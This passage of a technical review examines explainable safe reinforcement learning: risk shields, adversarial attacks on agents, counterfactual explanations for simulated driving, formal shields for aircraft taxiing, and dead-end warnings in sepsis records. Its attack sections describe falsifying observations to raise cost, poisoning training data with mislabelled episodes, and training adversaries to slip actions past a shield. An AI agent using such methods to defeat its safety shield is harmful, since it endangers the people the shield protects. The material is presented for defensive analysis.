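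Shefin and colleagues trained the risk critic to explain the agent and then reused it in the shield, which saves work. This reuse is a better argument for the hypothesis that safety is a product of explainability. But the explanation wasn't necessary for the protection, because Rahman and colleagues had already protected an agent with a critic that wasn't trained to explain anything.

### False observations

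The attack changes the navigation agent's actions. An attack on the agent's observations would pose a different problem, because the shield may rely on the same false readings.

*On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) studies such attacks on agents trained with a safety budget. The attacker can shift each observation only slightly. Earlier attacks mostly tried to lower the agent's reward, which doesn't always make it unsafe, since a car that stays still earns no reward but doesn't hit anything.

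Their maximum-cost attack picks the false observation s̃ that maximises

E[Q_cost(s, a)], with a drawn from π(· | s̃)

The agent chooses its action for the false situation, s̃, and the attacker calculates how bad that action will be in the real situation, s. The attacker finds s̃ by following gradients through the agent's network and a critic, so this version of the attack requires white-box access.

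The maximum-reward attack replaces Q_cost with an estimate of reward to push the agent towards higher reward. The best safe policy already earns as much as possible within its safety budget, so any behaviour that earns more must break the budget.

The robot that decides by coin toss at the door is an example. If false readings make it choose the gap every time, its average reward rises from 84.05 to 88.1, but its expected cost doubles from 0.01 to 0.02. An operator who monitors only the reward would think the robot had improved.

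The coin toss also uses up the robot's whole budget of 0.01. Liu and colleagues prove that the best policy always does this when exceeding the budget would earn more reward, provided the policy can switch between behaviors, as the coin toss does. Any attack that raises such a policy's cost therefore violates the constraint.

They also calculate how much harm one false observation can do. The expected cost rises by at most

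2Lε · (p · C + γC / (1 − γ))

Here ε is the largest possible shift in the observation, not the threshold used in xSRL. L measures how sharply the agent's choices change when its observation changes, p is the highest chance of entering an unsafe state on the next step, C is the largest cost of a single step, and γ is the discount factor.

Liu and colleagues conclude from the p term that an agent should keep its distance from danger, which is sensible, but distance has little effect on the limit. With C = 1, γ = 0.9 and Lε = 0.01, the limit is 0.20 if the agent is right beside an unsafe state (p = 1) and 0.18 if it can't reach one on the next step (p = 0). Halving L halves the limit in both cases. By this measure, reacting smoothly to changes in input helps an agent more than staying far from obstacles. Liu and colleagues defend the agent by training it on falsified observations, which changes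 its policy, whereas xSRL's patch does not.

The xSRL shield would be vulnerable to false observations if it used the agent's own readings. For example, if an obstacle is just to the agent's right but a false reading places the agent further left, the shield would compute Q_risk for the false position, find a low risk and let the agent turn right. A separate position sensor for the shield would help, as long as the attacker couldn't reach it too. Shefin and colleagues tested only attacks on the agent's actions.

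The maximum-reward attack should have little effect on the unpatched agent, which already maximises reward with no safety budget. It could become effective after the patch, because the agent gives up reward for safety whenever the shield makes it take a longer route. False readings that keep the shield from intervening would restore both the reward and the danger.

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation* (2026) describes an attack that needs only limited access to the agent's policy, less than earlier attacks required. The attacker supplies demonstrations of the behaviour they want and learns which false observations make the agent imitate the demonstrations. Adversarial training that works against reward-lowering attacks didn't stop this one. The paper also proves that an agent's sensitivity to changes in its observations affects how well it can be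 defended, especially early in an episode, which agrees with the role of L in the earlier formula.

### Poisoned recordings

An attacker can also act before the agent is trained. *Safe-RULE* (Jiang, Zhu and Kong, 2026) considers safe agents that learn entirely from a fixed set of recordings. In its tests, an attacker adds episodes of bad behaviour labelled with zero cost and a high reward. These episodes make up 5% or 15% of the data, and the agent learns from them that dangerous actions are safe and rewarding.

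The same trick might work against xSRL, whose risk critic also learns from recorded costs. A critic trained on collisions marked as harmless would rate them as low-risk. The graph would show a dangerous route as safe, and the shield would allow it.

Safe-RULE repairs an agent by making it unlearn the false episodes. It continues normal training on the clean data, while lowering the estimated reward for the false episodes and raising their estimated cost above the safety budget. This takes 5,000 training steps, compared with a million for the original training, but it changes the policy's weights.

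Jiang and colleagues tested four training algorithms on four simulated tasks, with three kinds of false episode and two amounts of each. The safety cost fell in 80 of the 96 combinations in their table. In the other 16, the cost was already 6.8 or lower. Some repairs also reduced the agent's reward. In one test with a simulated four-legged robot, the cost fell from 74.2 to 10.1 and the reward fell from 2,898 to 1,801.

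The method assumes that someone has identified the false episodes, which may be the hardest part. Strangely, the training objective as printed encourages the policy to choose actions with a high estimated cost in the situations from those episodes. Jiang and colleagues intend this to move the policy away from the poisoned behaviour, and overall costs did fall, but an engineer should check what the repaired agent does in those situations.

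### Testing a patch with a new attacker

The AdvEx-RL patch had an advantage in the Navigation 2 test. Its safety policy learned to act differently from a particular adversary, and the test used that same adversary to attack the agent. Neither Recovery RL nor SQRL uses that adversary in training. AdvEx-RL may still be the best patch, but the test can't show whether its safety policy works well in general or only against the adversary used in its training.

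A fairer test would use an adversary from another source. A harder one would train a new adversary against the patched agent, with the shield running:

maximise E[Σ c(s, shield(s, a))]

where a is the adversary's action and shield(s, a) is whatever the shield lets through or substitutes. This adversary would learn that the shield blocks an action with a risk of 0.95. It might instead force several actions just below the threshold, each taking the agent a little closer to a place where the safety policy can't rescue it. Shefin and colleagues only repeated the original attack.

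KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, shows how much this can matter. It plays far better than any human, but an adversary found in 2022 beat it in 97.3% of games, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website. In what is called the cyclic attack, the adversary gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group and then captures the ring, which KataGo wrongly evaluates as safe. The adversary otherwise plays poorly and loses to human amateurs.

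KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions typical of the attack. The retrained program beat the original adversary. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then trained new adversaries against this defence and two others: nine rounds of alternating attack and defence, and a different kind of neural network called a vision transformer (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024).

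| Defence | New attack | KataGo's search per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 version | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 version | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 version | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
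| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The third column counts search visits, a measure of how far the program looks ahead. 64 visits are enough for KataGo to play at a superhuman level. In the new gift attack, KataGo pointlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions.

The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the project, reports that the cyclic attack's success rate against the December 2023 version fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo searched 16 times as much. But the attackers needed much less computing power than the defenders. The gift adversary used 6% as much as its victim's training did, and the separately trained cyclic adversary used less than 5%.

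Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack is easy. A developer who tested KataGo only with the original adversary would have called the practice positions a complete success. The Navigation 2 test has the same limitation because it repeats the old attack, so it can't show whether the xSRL patch would withstand a new adversary. The patch might withstand one, since a shield works differently from retraining and the course has only a few fixed obstacles.

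Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026 (강, 2026, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*). The match didn't test the cyclic attack. Shin had a two-stone head start and KataGo had 20 seconds per move, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Shin won the second game by protecting that lead.

A month later, the Chinese champion Ke Jie said in a live broadcast that people can now beat the strongest Go programs by playing chaotic, foolish-looking moves, even after giving the program a nine-stone head start. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), which reported the remarks, gives no win rate or program version, so the 56% against the May 2024 version is still better evidence of how often the weakness can be exploited.

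## Explained safety in simulated driving and aircraft taxiing

Unlike the fixed obstacles in Navigation 2, the obstacles on a road are other vehicles, so the safety of an action depends partly on what their drivers do next. Researchers explain driving agents in two main ways. Some alter the traffic in a scene until the agent would act differently, which shows something its choice depends on. Others explain the shield that restricts the driving policy rather than the policy itself. The evidence for both comes from simulators and mathematical models, not from real roads or runways.

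### Altering the traffic to change the agent's action

A counterfactual explanation shows the smallest change to a situation that would have made the agent act differently. For example, an agent might speed up on an open highway but slow down if a car appeared just ahead. The altered scene suggests that the agent sped up because its lane was clear.

Samadi, Koufos and colleagues (2024), in *SAFE-RL*, generate such scenes as images. The agent stays fixed, and the method has four steps:

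1. Run the agent and record the last four frames it received at each step, the action it took and a saliency map of the frames. Computing the map requires the agent's weights.
2. Choose another action, a′, such as "slower" instead of "faster".
3. Give the frames, the map and a′ to a generator, a neural network that produces four altered frames.
4. Feed the altered frames to the agent and check whether it now chooses a′.

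The generator trains against a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell altered frames from real ones. This pushes the generator towards realistic scenes. Its training also includes several penalties, two of which are

−log π(a′ | s′) and ‖(s − s′) ⊙ (1 − m)‖₁

where s is the original set of frames, s′ is the altered set, π is the agent's policy and m is the saliency map, with values between 0 and 1. The logarithm is close to zero if the agent would almost certainly take a′ in the altered scene. The other penalty adds up the changes to all the pixels, each multiplied by 1 − m. Changing a pixel by 10 brightness levels costs 1 where the saliency is 0.9 and 9 where it is 0.1, so the generator concentrates its changes on the bright areas. Further penalties make it predict the saliency map of the altered scene and require that it can turn that scene back into the original.

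An inaccurate saliency map can't produce a false success, because the agent's own output determines whether its action has changed. But if the map gives low saliency to something that influences the agent, the penalty discourages the generator from changing it, so that influence can stay hidden.

### Results on the highway and the roundabout

The two driving tasks come from highway-env, a simple simulator that draws vehicles as rectangles seen from above. Samadi and colleagues tested agents from three training algorithms and compared SAFE-RL with two earlier image generators, from *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) and *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023). The table gives the share of altered scenes in which the agent switched to the requested action, with the share of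 changed pixels in brackets.

| Task and agent | Olson and colleagues | Huber and colleagues | SAFE-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, DQN | 99.8% (99.3%) | 73.9% (79.5%) | 100% (57.9%) |
| Highway, PPO | 80.6% (88.6%) | 75.2% (73.4%) | 100% (52.4%) |
| Highway, A2C | 88.4% (89.3%) | 78.1% (59.3%) | 99.0% (48.9%) |
| Roundabout, DQN | no result | 81.7% (100%) | 100% (48.5%) |
| Roundabout, PPO | no result | 73.1% (100%) | 99.9% (44.7%) |
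| Roundabout, A2C | no result | 28.1% (100%) | 60.0% (48.1%) |

SAFE-RL did best in every row, although it changed about half the pixels. In the roundabout, the 2023 generator changed every pixel by a tiny amount, so its average change was smaller than SAFE-RL's. SAFE-RL worked less well in two of the three Atari games, succeeding in only 39% to 57% of cases.

The saliency map accounts for much of the improvement. Removing the two penalties that use it lowered the DQN highway agent's success rate from 100% to 77.4% and raised the share of changed pixels from 57.9% to 78.2%. The pixel penalty kept the changes small, and predicting the new saliency map made them more effective.

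### What an altered scene can reveal

Samadi and colleagues examine one scene where the DQN agent chose "faster". SAFE-RL surrounded the agent's car with vehicles in every lane to make it choose "slower", and blocked the lane ahead and the lane on the right to make it move left. They conclude that the agent's policy is rational, because it needed reasonable changes like these before it acted differently.

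The scenes don't justify that conclusion. Each shows one change that is enough to alter the action, but other changes might do the same. An agent that brakes for a car ahead might also brake for a harmless car far behind, and the generator needs to produce only one of these scenes. The discriminator also favours typical traffic, which makes a sensible-looking reason more likely to appear than a strange one. For the action "idle", SAFE-RL blocked the right lane, but the agent was already at top speed and rated "idle" and "faster" equally, so almost any change might have changed its choice.

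Samadi and colleagues also don't report running the altered scenes in the simulator. A scene counts as a success if the agent switches to "slower", even if slowing down there would cause a collision. Like most saliency methods, SAFE-RL changes the image without changing the underlying state.

The best evidence that altered scenes can expose a fault comes from Space Invaders. Olson and colleagues trained one ordinary agent and one that couldn't see its own ship. The two had almost equal scores, and people couldn't identify the flawed agent by watching them play. Thirty people then examined altered scenes for both agents and became significantly better at identifying the flawed one (p = 0.0011). The clue was that the ship never changed position in the flawed agent's altered scenes. Examples from Huber and colleagues show the same pattern for a flawed agent, while the ship sometimes did change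 position in scenes for a normal agent.

A driving agent that ignores the left lane should be detectable in a similar way, since adding a car there wouldn't change its action. An engineer would have to compare many scenes to notice this, and wouldn't know beforehand that a fault existed, whereas the participants knew that one of the two agents was faulty. A generator may not be necessary, since another 30 people also improved significantly (p = 0.0009) when shown real frames, picked from 25 million recorded steps, in which the agent had acted differently.

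### Finding out whether a crash was avoidable

An altered scene may also be impossible to reach. In *ACTER*, Gajcin and Dusparic (2024) give the example of a car that would not have crashed had it been in the left lane, but couldn't have moved there because another vehicle was in the way. ACTER therefore changes the car's actions instead of the scene. It goes back to five steps before the crash, keeps the other vehicles' behavior the same, and searches for a series of actions that is similar to the original but avoids the collision.

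In highway-env, the agent crashed in 247 of 1,000 runs, and ACTER found alternative actions that avoided 89% of the crashes. These actions are stronger evidence of a weakness than an altered image, because they show that the agent had a better option. When the other vehicles behaved differently, the alternative actions still avoided a crash 85% of the time on average.

Gajcin and Dusparic also tried simpler rules that pick one step and test random actions there. Picking steps where the agent was least certain avoided 53% of the crashes. Picking steps with the largest gap between the best and worst Q-values, a common way to find decisive steps, avoided only 23%. ACTER has an advantage in this comparison because it can change several actions, but the results suggest that the steps most decisive for reward are often not where a crash can be prevented.

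People didn't benefit much from seeing these alternatives. Sixty participants studied ten crashes. Half of the participants saw ACTER's full explanation, and the other half saw only the step to change. On new crashes, the full-explanation group identified the right step in 42.6% of cases and found a correct alternative in 17.0%, compared with 42.2% and 18.5% for the other group. The full-explanation group was nevertheless significantly more confident.

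Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, return to altering the scene, but rerun each version in a simulator. Their car has a neural-network controller and drives along a track with 15 to 19 obstacles. After a crash, they look for two sets of obstacles:

- a sufficient set, which causes the same crash with everything else removed
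- a necessary set, whose removal changes the outcome.

Both sets are minimal, meaning that no smaller part of either would do. In one crash, obstacles 3, 5 and 6 were sufficient. Removing obstacle 3 alone didn't change the outcome, because 1, 5 and 6 were also sufficient, but removing 1 and 3 together did. A sufficient set gives an engineer a repeatable test, since the crash can be reproduced while the rest of the track varies. A necessary set needs more care, because removing it guarantees only that the car no longer fails in the same way, and the car might still hit a different obstacle.

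Yaacov and colleagues then moved the obstacles in the necessary sets to create similar scenes without the original crash. In the simulator LiteRacer this always worked, but so did random changes. Their scenes were usually closer to the original than those from the other methods, and in the harder simulator, MetaDrive, they also avoided the crash more often. They did not change the controller, so the method locates failures but does not repair them.

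### Explaining the shield and leaving the driver opaque

In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Rieder, Pranger and colleagues (2025) compute a shield from a formal model of the environment. They explain why the shield allows some actions and blocks others, rather than why the agent drives as it does.

Their measure of risk is the lowest achievable probability of a safety violation. For a state s and the next h steps, it is

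risk(s, h) = min over all policies of P(violation within h steps from s)

The risk of an action averages this over the states s′ that might follow:

risk(s, a, h) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · risk(s′, h − 1)

An action is safe if its risk is no higher than a chosen limit, ε. Every state then belongs to one of four classes.

| Class | Violation so far | Actions within the limit | The shield allows |
|---|---|---|---|
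| Safe | No | All | Every action |
| Critical | No | Some | Only the actions within the limit |
| Dangerous | No | None | Only the least risky action |
| Unsafe | Yes | Not applicable | Nothing |

Unlike xSRL's risk critic, this measure doesn't depend on the agent, so an engineer can retrain or replace the driving policy and keep the same shield and explanations.

### Three levels of explanation for one car

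A computed shield is a table of the allowed actions for each state, and it is too large for people to learn much from reading it. Rieder and colleagues convert it into decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no tests on the state. In their example, a car is at position 3, an object is at position 7, and the shield blocks the car's attempt to keep its speed.

1. The level 1 tree classifies the state. The distance is 4 metres, and states with a distance between 3 and 10 metres are critical, so some actions are too risky.
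2. The level 2 tree covers only the states that reach the same answer at level 1, and shows which actions are safe. Below 5 metres, the car has to brake. Above 5 metres, it could also keep its speed.
3. The level 3 tree shows what would follow from the blocked action. If the car keeps its speed, it moves to position 5, only 2 metres from the object. Even if it then brakes, it hits the object within two steps.

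Engineers compute the level 1 tree in advance and the other two on request. The trees explain only the limits on the agent. At 6 metres, for example, both braking and keeping speed would be safe, and the trees don't explain why the neural network chooses one over the other.

### A risk of 0.08 on a frozen lake

The highway shields allow no risk. Rieder and colleagues show how a risk limit above zero works in Frozen Lake, a grid with holes, where each move has a 0.05 chance of slipping in another direction. With the limit set at 0.075, the shield blocked a move north at position (6, 7) because the move's risk was at least 0.08.

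The level 3 tree for this move lists the most likely paths into a hole, assuming the agent takes the safest action at every later step. The program adds up the probabilities of these paths and stops once the total passes the limit of 0.075, in this case at 0.08, so the true risk could be higher. The tree justifies the decision only relative to that limit and doesn't explain why the limit is 0.075 instead of 0.1.

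The limit also applies to each decision separately. Suppose every step beside a hole has a 0.05 chance of falling in, and the agent could always walk away safely afterwards. The shield allows each step, since 0.05 is below 0.075. But an agent that takes 20 such steps has about a 0.64 chance of falling in (1 − 0.95²⁰).

The shield helped the agents learn. Over five training runs, the shielded agents learned to reach the goal, while the unshielded ones stayed near the start to avoid the holes.

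### How small the trees are

| Task | Shield entries | Single tree | Level 1 tree | Average level 2 tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
| Taxiing, first version | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |
| Taxiing, second version | 1,107 | 37 | 33 | 5 |

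Tree size is the number of nodes, counting both questions and answers. In the largest highway task, someone trying to understand one decision has about 102 nodes to look at instead of 555. The paper's appendix gives slightly different sizes, just under 70 and 36, but a similar total.

Most of the reduction comes from replacing 232,216 entries with a tree of 555 nodes. The two-level version shortens each explanation but not necessarily the whole set. A binary tree with 57 nodes has 29 answers, and each critical or dangerous answer needs its own level 2 tree. If 12 answers need one, the complete set is larger than the single tree. In the simplest highway task, the two levels together have 10 nodes and the single tree has 7.

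The sizes also depend on the questions, which Rieder and colleagues partly wrote by hand. One question for the highway uses the distance left after accelerating:

d − (v + Δv − v_front) − 20

Here d is the distance to the vehicle in front, v is the car's speed, v_front is the speed of the vehicle in front, Δv is the car's increase in speed, and 20 metres is the safety margin. At a distance of 30 metres, with speeds of 25 and 22 metres per step and an increase of 3, the result is 4 metres, so the car can accelerate. This whole calculation counts as one node in the tree. Rieder and colleagues say that another hand-written question, about lane changes, would make the largest tree drastically smaller. But anyone using the tree would have to understand that question too.

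### Keeping an aircraft on the centreline

In the taxiing task, an aircraft has to follow the centreline of a taxiway. It can go straight or steer left or right in steps of 5°, and its heading must stay less than 20° off the centreline. In a slippery version, steering has a 10% chance of turning the aircraft by 10° instead of 5°.

The trees for this task are easy to check. On dry ground, the level 1 tree splits headings at 12°. Headings come in multiples of 5°, so 10° falls on one side and 15° on the other. One more step in the wrong direction takes the aircraft from 10° to 15°, which is allowed, or from 15° to 20°, which the shield has to prevent. On slippery ground, a turn of 10° could take the aircraft from 10° to 20°, and the split moves to 7°.

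A readable tree can also expose a mistake in the safety requirement. The paper's main text sets the largest allowed distance from the centreline at 0.8 metres, while the appendix gives 80 decimetres, or 8 metres. The shield probably enforces 8 metres, because the tree splits at 40 decimetres, or 4 metres, which would make no sense if the limit were 0.8 metres. An engineer who expected 0.8 metres could find the error in the tree but would probably miss it in a table of 1,105 entries.

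Rieder and colleagues did not train an agent on the taxiing task because the simulator's code isn't public. The results show that the shield has a compact description, but not that it kept an aircraft on its path.

### What the guarantee depends on

With a limit of zero, every allowed action leads only to states where at least one risk-free action remains, so a car that starts in a safe or critical state can never be forced into a violation.

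The safety guarantee holds only in the model. In the largest highway task, the shielded agent still crashed a few times during training, although the shield allowed no risk. Rieder and colleagues attribute these crashes to small inaccuracies in their model of the simulator. The trees matched the shield on every state in the model, but this couldn't correct errors in the model itself. Real traffic would be harder to model accurately than highway-env, which is a simple program.

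The method also needs a limited number of discrete states, so continuous distances and speeds have to be rounded, which can change the answer. If a program rounds 4.6 metres up to 5, the shield in the example might let the car keep its speed when it needs to brake. Finer steps reduce this error but multiply the number of states. Going from two lanes at fixed speed to three at variable speed already made the table about 650 times larger.

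The choice of questions affects only how readable the trees are, not the guarantee. Rieder and colleagues measured readability by tree size and left a user study for future work. Tree size is a weak measure of how well people understand a tree. People in the ACTER study did no better when they received more information, and adding risk estimates to the xSRL graph made little difference to what people understood.

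Like the xSRL graph, the trees are not part of the protection, so they can improve safety only if an engineer reads them and notices that the model or the requirement is wrong.

### Turning explanations into repairs

*A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) treats locating a fault, explaining it and repairing it as separate problems. Few methods connect all three without changing the agent's weights. LEGIBLE, presented in *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, 2025), is one of them.

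LEGIBLE first learns simple rules that describe what the agent does, such as changing to the left lane when a car is close ahead. It then extends them to similar situations, for instance by swapping left and right, and makes the agent follow the extended rules. If the reward rises significantly, the agent had learned the right behaviour in one situation but not in its mirror image. Finally, LEGIBLE combines the helpful rules into a patch that overrides the agent's choices.

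| Task in highway-env | Original policy | With rules | Trained twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 41.7 | 110.4 | 68.9 |
| Highway-fast | 48.1 | 193.8 | 74.3 |
| Merging | 23.8 | 28.7 | 25.6 |
| Intersection | 11.5 | 12.7 | 11.7 |
| Roundabout | 361.0 | 777.2 | 499.0 |

The figures are average rewards over five policies. The rules gave higher rewards than doubling the training time in every task, though the gain at the intersection was small. In this method the explanation itself patches the agent, rather than only guiding an engineer. But Tappler and colleagues measured reward and didn't count crashes, so the safety benefit is uncertain.

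It is also unclear how much the explanation contributed. Tappler and colleagues used random rules of similar length as a control. In the highway, highway-fast and merging tasks, the random rules revealed weaknesses in 14%, 20% and 24% of tests, respectively, compared with 5%, 12% and 16% for LEGIBLE's rules. The 5% is about what chance alone could produce at their significance threshold. LEGIBLE's rules did better at the intersection and the roundabout. The table of rewards doesn't include a patch built from the best random rules, which would be the fairest comparison.

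Several methods repair driving agents by training them further. *RefineDrive* (2026) diagnoses failures from simulator data on when the agent's car first caused a collision, what it hit and where that object appeared in the camera image. It then looks for the smallest change of path that would have been safe. *CounterPlay* (2026) goes back to an earlier point in a failed drive, tries other driving styles and trains the policy on the attempts that succeed. Most of the failures it addresses are timeouts, where a cautious car keeps giving way or gets stuck, much like the deadlocks a shield can cause. *CRRL* (2026) learns a causal model from driving logs and uses it to guide the agent's recovery from trouble.

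In *D'BEAST*, Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026) trace a driving agent's decisions back to its training. The agent drives in CARLA, a detailed city simulator. Because it stores its Q-values in a table instead of a neural network, they can repeat the recorded training exactly while leaving out chosen experiences. In one case, the agent braked and steered left because going straight in the same state had taken it off the road in training episode 435, and without that experience it would have gone straight.

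The trained agent completed a 232-metre loop from 33 of 40 starting positions. After Irfan and colleagues removed all the bad experiences, such as collisions and near misses, from the last part of its training, it completed the loop from none of them. However, these experiences made up 22% of the training steps in that part, and they ran no control that removed as many ordinary steps.

For 47 decisions made shortly before one of the altered agents failed, the researchers looked for the experiences that led the original agent to choose differently. In 46 cases, removing a small group of experiences, often just one, made the original agent choose the failing action too. In a separate test, an altered agent drove up to a decision of this kind and the original agent then took over. The nine valid runs began from positions already used to check the agent's progress in training. The original agent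 reached the goal in three of them, but in none when those experiences were removed. In the other six, it took over too late, one to four steps before the car left the road. The method explains decisions but doesn't repair them, and a driving agent with a neural network would need estimates instead of exact replay.

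## Medical treatment: sepsis care and insulin dosing

Gajcin and Dusparic replayed a simulated car's crashes with different actions to find out whether it could have avoided them. Nobody can replay a patient's illness with different drugs, or let an agent try random doses to see which ones do harm, so agents for hospital treatment learn from records of what doctors did and what happened next. This approach is called offline reinforcement learning. If doctors never gave a large dose to a certain kind of patient, the records can't show what effect it would have had.

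The body also responds slowly to treatment. *Personalized Type 1 Diabetes Management* (Taku, Gupta and Singhal, 2026) reports that rapid-acting insulin reaches its peak effect within 90 to 120 minutes. A glucose sensor that reports every five minutes produces 18 to 24 readings in that time, so an agent could order several more doses before the first reaches its peak effect.

The evidence on sepsis is mostly retrospective, drawn from patients whom doctors have already treated, while the evidence on insulin comes mostly from simulators. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control* (2020) points out that credible simulators exist for blood glucose but not for many other health problems.

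### A rule for avoiding dead-ends

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), but these treatments can make a patient worse. In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) look for treatments to avoid rather than the best treatment.

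A dead-end is a state from which the patient will die whatever treatment follows, though death may be hours or days away. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a car that is too close to an obstacle to brake in time. The car hasn't crashed yet, but no policy can prevent the crash.

Fatemi and colleagues limit each treatment according to its chance of leading to a dead-end:

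if P_D(s, a) + F_D(s, a) ≥ λ, then π(s, a) ≤ 1 − λ

P_D is the chance that treatment a takes the patient from state s into a dead-end, F_D is the chance of immediate death, and π(s, a) is the probability that the policy chooses the treatment. If P_D and F_D add up to at least 80%, the policy may choose that treatment at most 20% of the time.

Nobody can apply this rule directly, because hospital records don't mark which states were dead-ends. Fatemi and colleagues instead train a value function, Q_D, with a reward of −1 for death, 0 for everything else and no discounting. For any state and treatment, they show that its value breaks down into three chances:

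−Q_D = P_D + F_D + M_D

Here M_D is the chance that the patient escapes both dangers for now but dies later despite the best possible treatment. Suppose a treatment leads to a dead-end 60% of the time and to immediate death 10% of the time. In the other 30% of cases the patient reaches a state where one in five would die even with the best care, so M_D is 0.06 and −Q_D is 0.76. The policy can then follow a simpler limit:

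π(s, a) ≤ 1 + Q_D(s, a)

This allows the treatment at most 24% of the time, slightly less than the 30% that the original rule permits.

So −Q_D is the lowest achievable probability of death after the treatment, much like the risk measure in Rieder and colleagues' shield. Real care is never perfect, so the actual risk will be higher than a correctly estimated −Q_D.

A second value function, Q_R, is trained with a reward of +1 for recovery and estimates the highest achievable chance of recovery. The method raises a flag only when both estimates pass their thresholds, because neural networks make errors. If the estimates were perfect and every patient either recovered or died, Q_R would equal 1 + Q_D and the second function would be redundant.

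Warning against a treatment requires only records of similar patients who did badly after it, whereas recommending one requires knowing how every alternative would have turned out. The networks rate every treatment, but doctors may have hardly ever given the one with the lowest estimated risk, so its rating could be little more than a guess. In a true dead-end the limit is zero for every treatment, so the rule can't help a doctor who still has to choose one.

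### Red flags in the records of 19,611 patients

Fatemi and colleagues used MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records from a hospital in Boston. Of the 19,611 sepsis patients they selected, 1,881 died. One network encoded 44 measurements, grouped into four-hour steps, as a state. Two other networks estimated Q_D and Q_R for 25 treatments, which combined five levels of fluid with five levels of vasopressor.

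A treatment gets a red flag if its Q_D is below −0.25 and its Q_R is below 0.75. A state gets a red flag if the medians of Q_D and Q_R over all 25 treatments are below those thresholds. The table shows the results for test patients whose stays were long enough, with time counted back from the end of the record.

| Hours before the end | Treatment flagged, survivors | Treatment flagged, patients who died | State flagged, survivors | State flagged, patients who died |
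|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.7% | 2.7% | 0.2% | 2.7% |
| 24 | 0.6% | 12.2% | 0.1% | 10.6% |
| 12 | 0.4% | 12.8% | 0.2% | 14.7% |
| 8 | 0.6% | 13.4% | 0.2% | 17.8% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 20.1% | 0.3% | 22.0% |

At each of these times, few survivors had a red flag, but most of the patients who died didn't have one either. Four hours before the end, 78% of the patients who died had no red flag on their state. Long-lasting flags distinguished the two groups better, since 32.6% of the patients who died stayed on a red flag for more than eight hours, compared with 0.5% of survivors.

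The warnings look more certain in the figures than they would on a ward, where nobody knows how many hours remain. Fatemi and colleagues also examined test patients whose first flag, red or yellow (a looser warning), came at least 24 hours into the record and 16 hours before its end. Of these, 77 survived and 74 died. The 16-hour cutoff probably excluded many patients who died soon after their first flag, but many patients clearly survived after one.

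The paper concludes that dead-ends exist in the data and that about 12% of the treatments given to dying patients 24 hours before death were detrimental, but the evidence supports a weaker claim. A red flag requires an estimated risk of only 25%, while a dead-end means certain death. Proving that a patient was in a dead-end would require showing that no other treatment could have worked, and the records contain only the treatment the patient received. Fatemi and colleagues warn doctors not to interpret red flags as exact dead-ends.

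The estimates began to fall sharply 4 to 8 hours before the first flag, just as doctors greatly increased fluids and vasopressors. Fatemi and colleagues suggest the choice of treatment may have contributed to the decline. Doctors may also have increased treatment because they saw the patient getting worse. No doctor used the flags to treat anyone, so the study can't show whether using them would save lives.

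### Earlier warnings from the worst cases

*Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi, 2023) replaces the average outcome with an average over the worst cases, such as the worst 10%. It also adds a training penalty that discourages optimistic estimates for treatments missing from the records. In 6,188 patients from MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the database, this method raised flags about 10 hours earlier on average than the original method.

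It also separated the two groups better. The area under the ROC curve, roughly the chance that a patient who died is ranked as riskier than one who survived, rose from 0.66 to 0.79. Random guessing would give 0.5. The penalty alone raised the area to 0.77, as did estimating the whole range of outcomes without the penalty.

The better ranking more likely comes from how the networks learn than from the worst-case average. The only outcomes here are death (−1) and survival (0). With a 5% risk of death, half of the worst 10% of cases are deaths, so the worst-case average is −0.5. With a 10% risk or more, it is −1. An exact calculation would therefore only multiply small risks by ten, which has the same effect as lowering the alarm threshold.

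Flags came earlier for both survivors and patients who died. A doctor would have more time to act, but would also spend longer responding to false alarms.

### How the records can mislead an agent

Suppose 100 patients look identical in the records, but the doctor at the bedside can see that 50 of them are sicker. The sicker patients would die 60% of the time on a low dose of a drug and 40% of the time on a high dose. The other 50 would die 10% of the time on either dose. The doctor gives the high dose to the sicker patients and the low dose to the others, so the records show 40% deaths after the high dose and 10% after the low one. A network that learned these figures perfectly would put a red flag on the high dose, even though that dose saves ten of the sicker patients.

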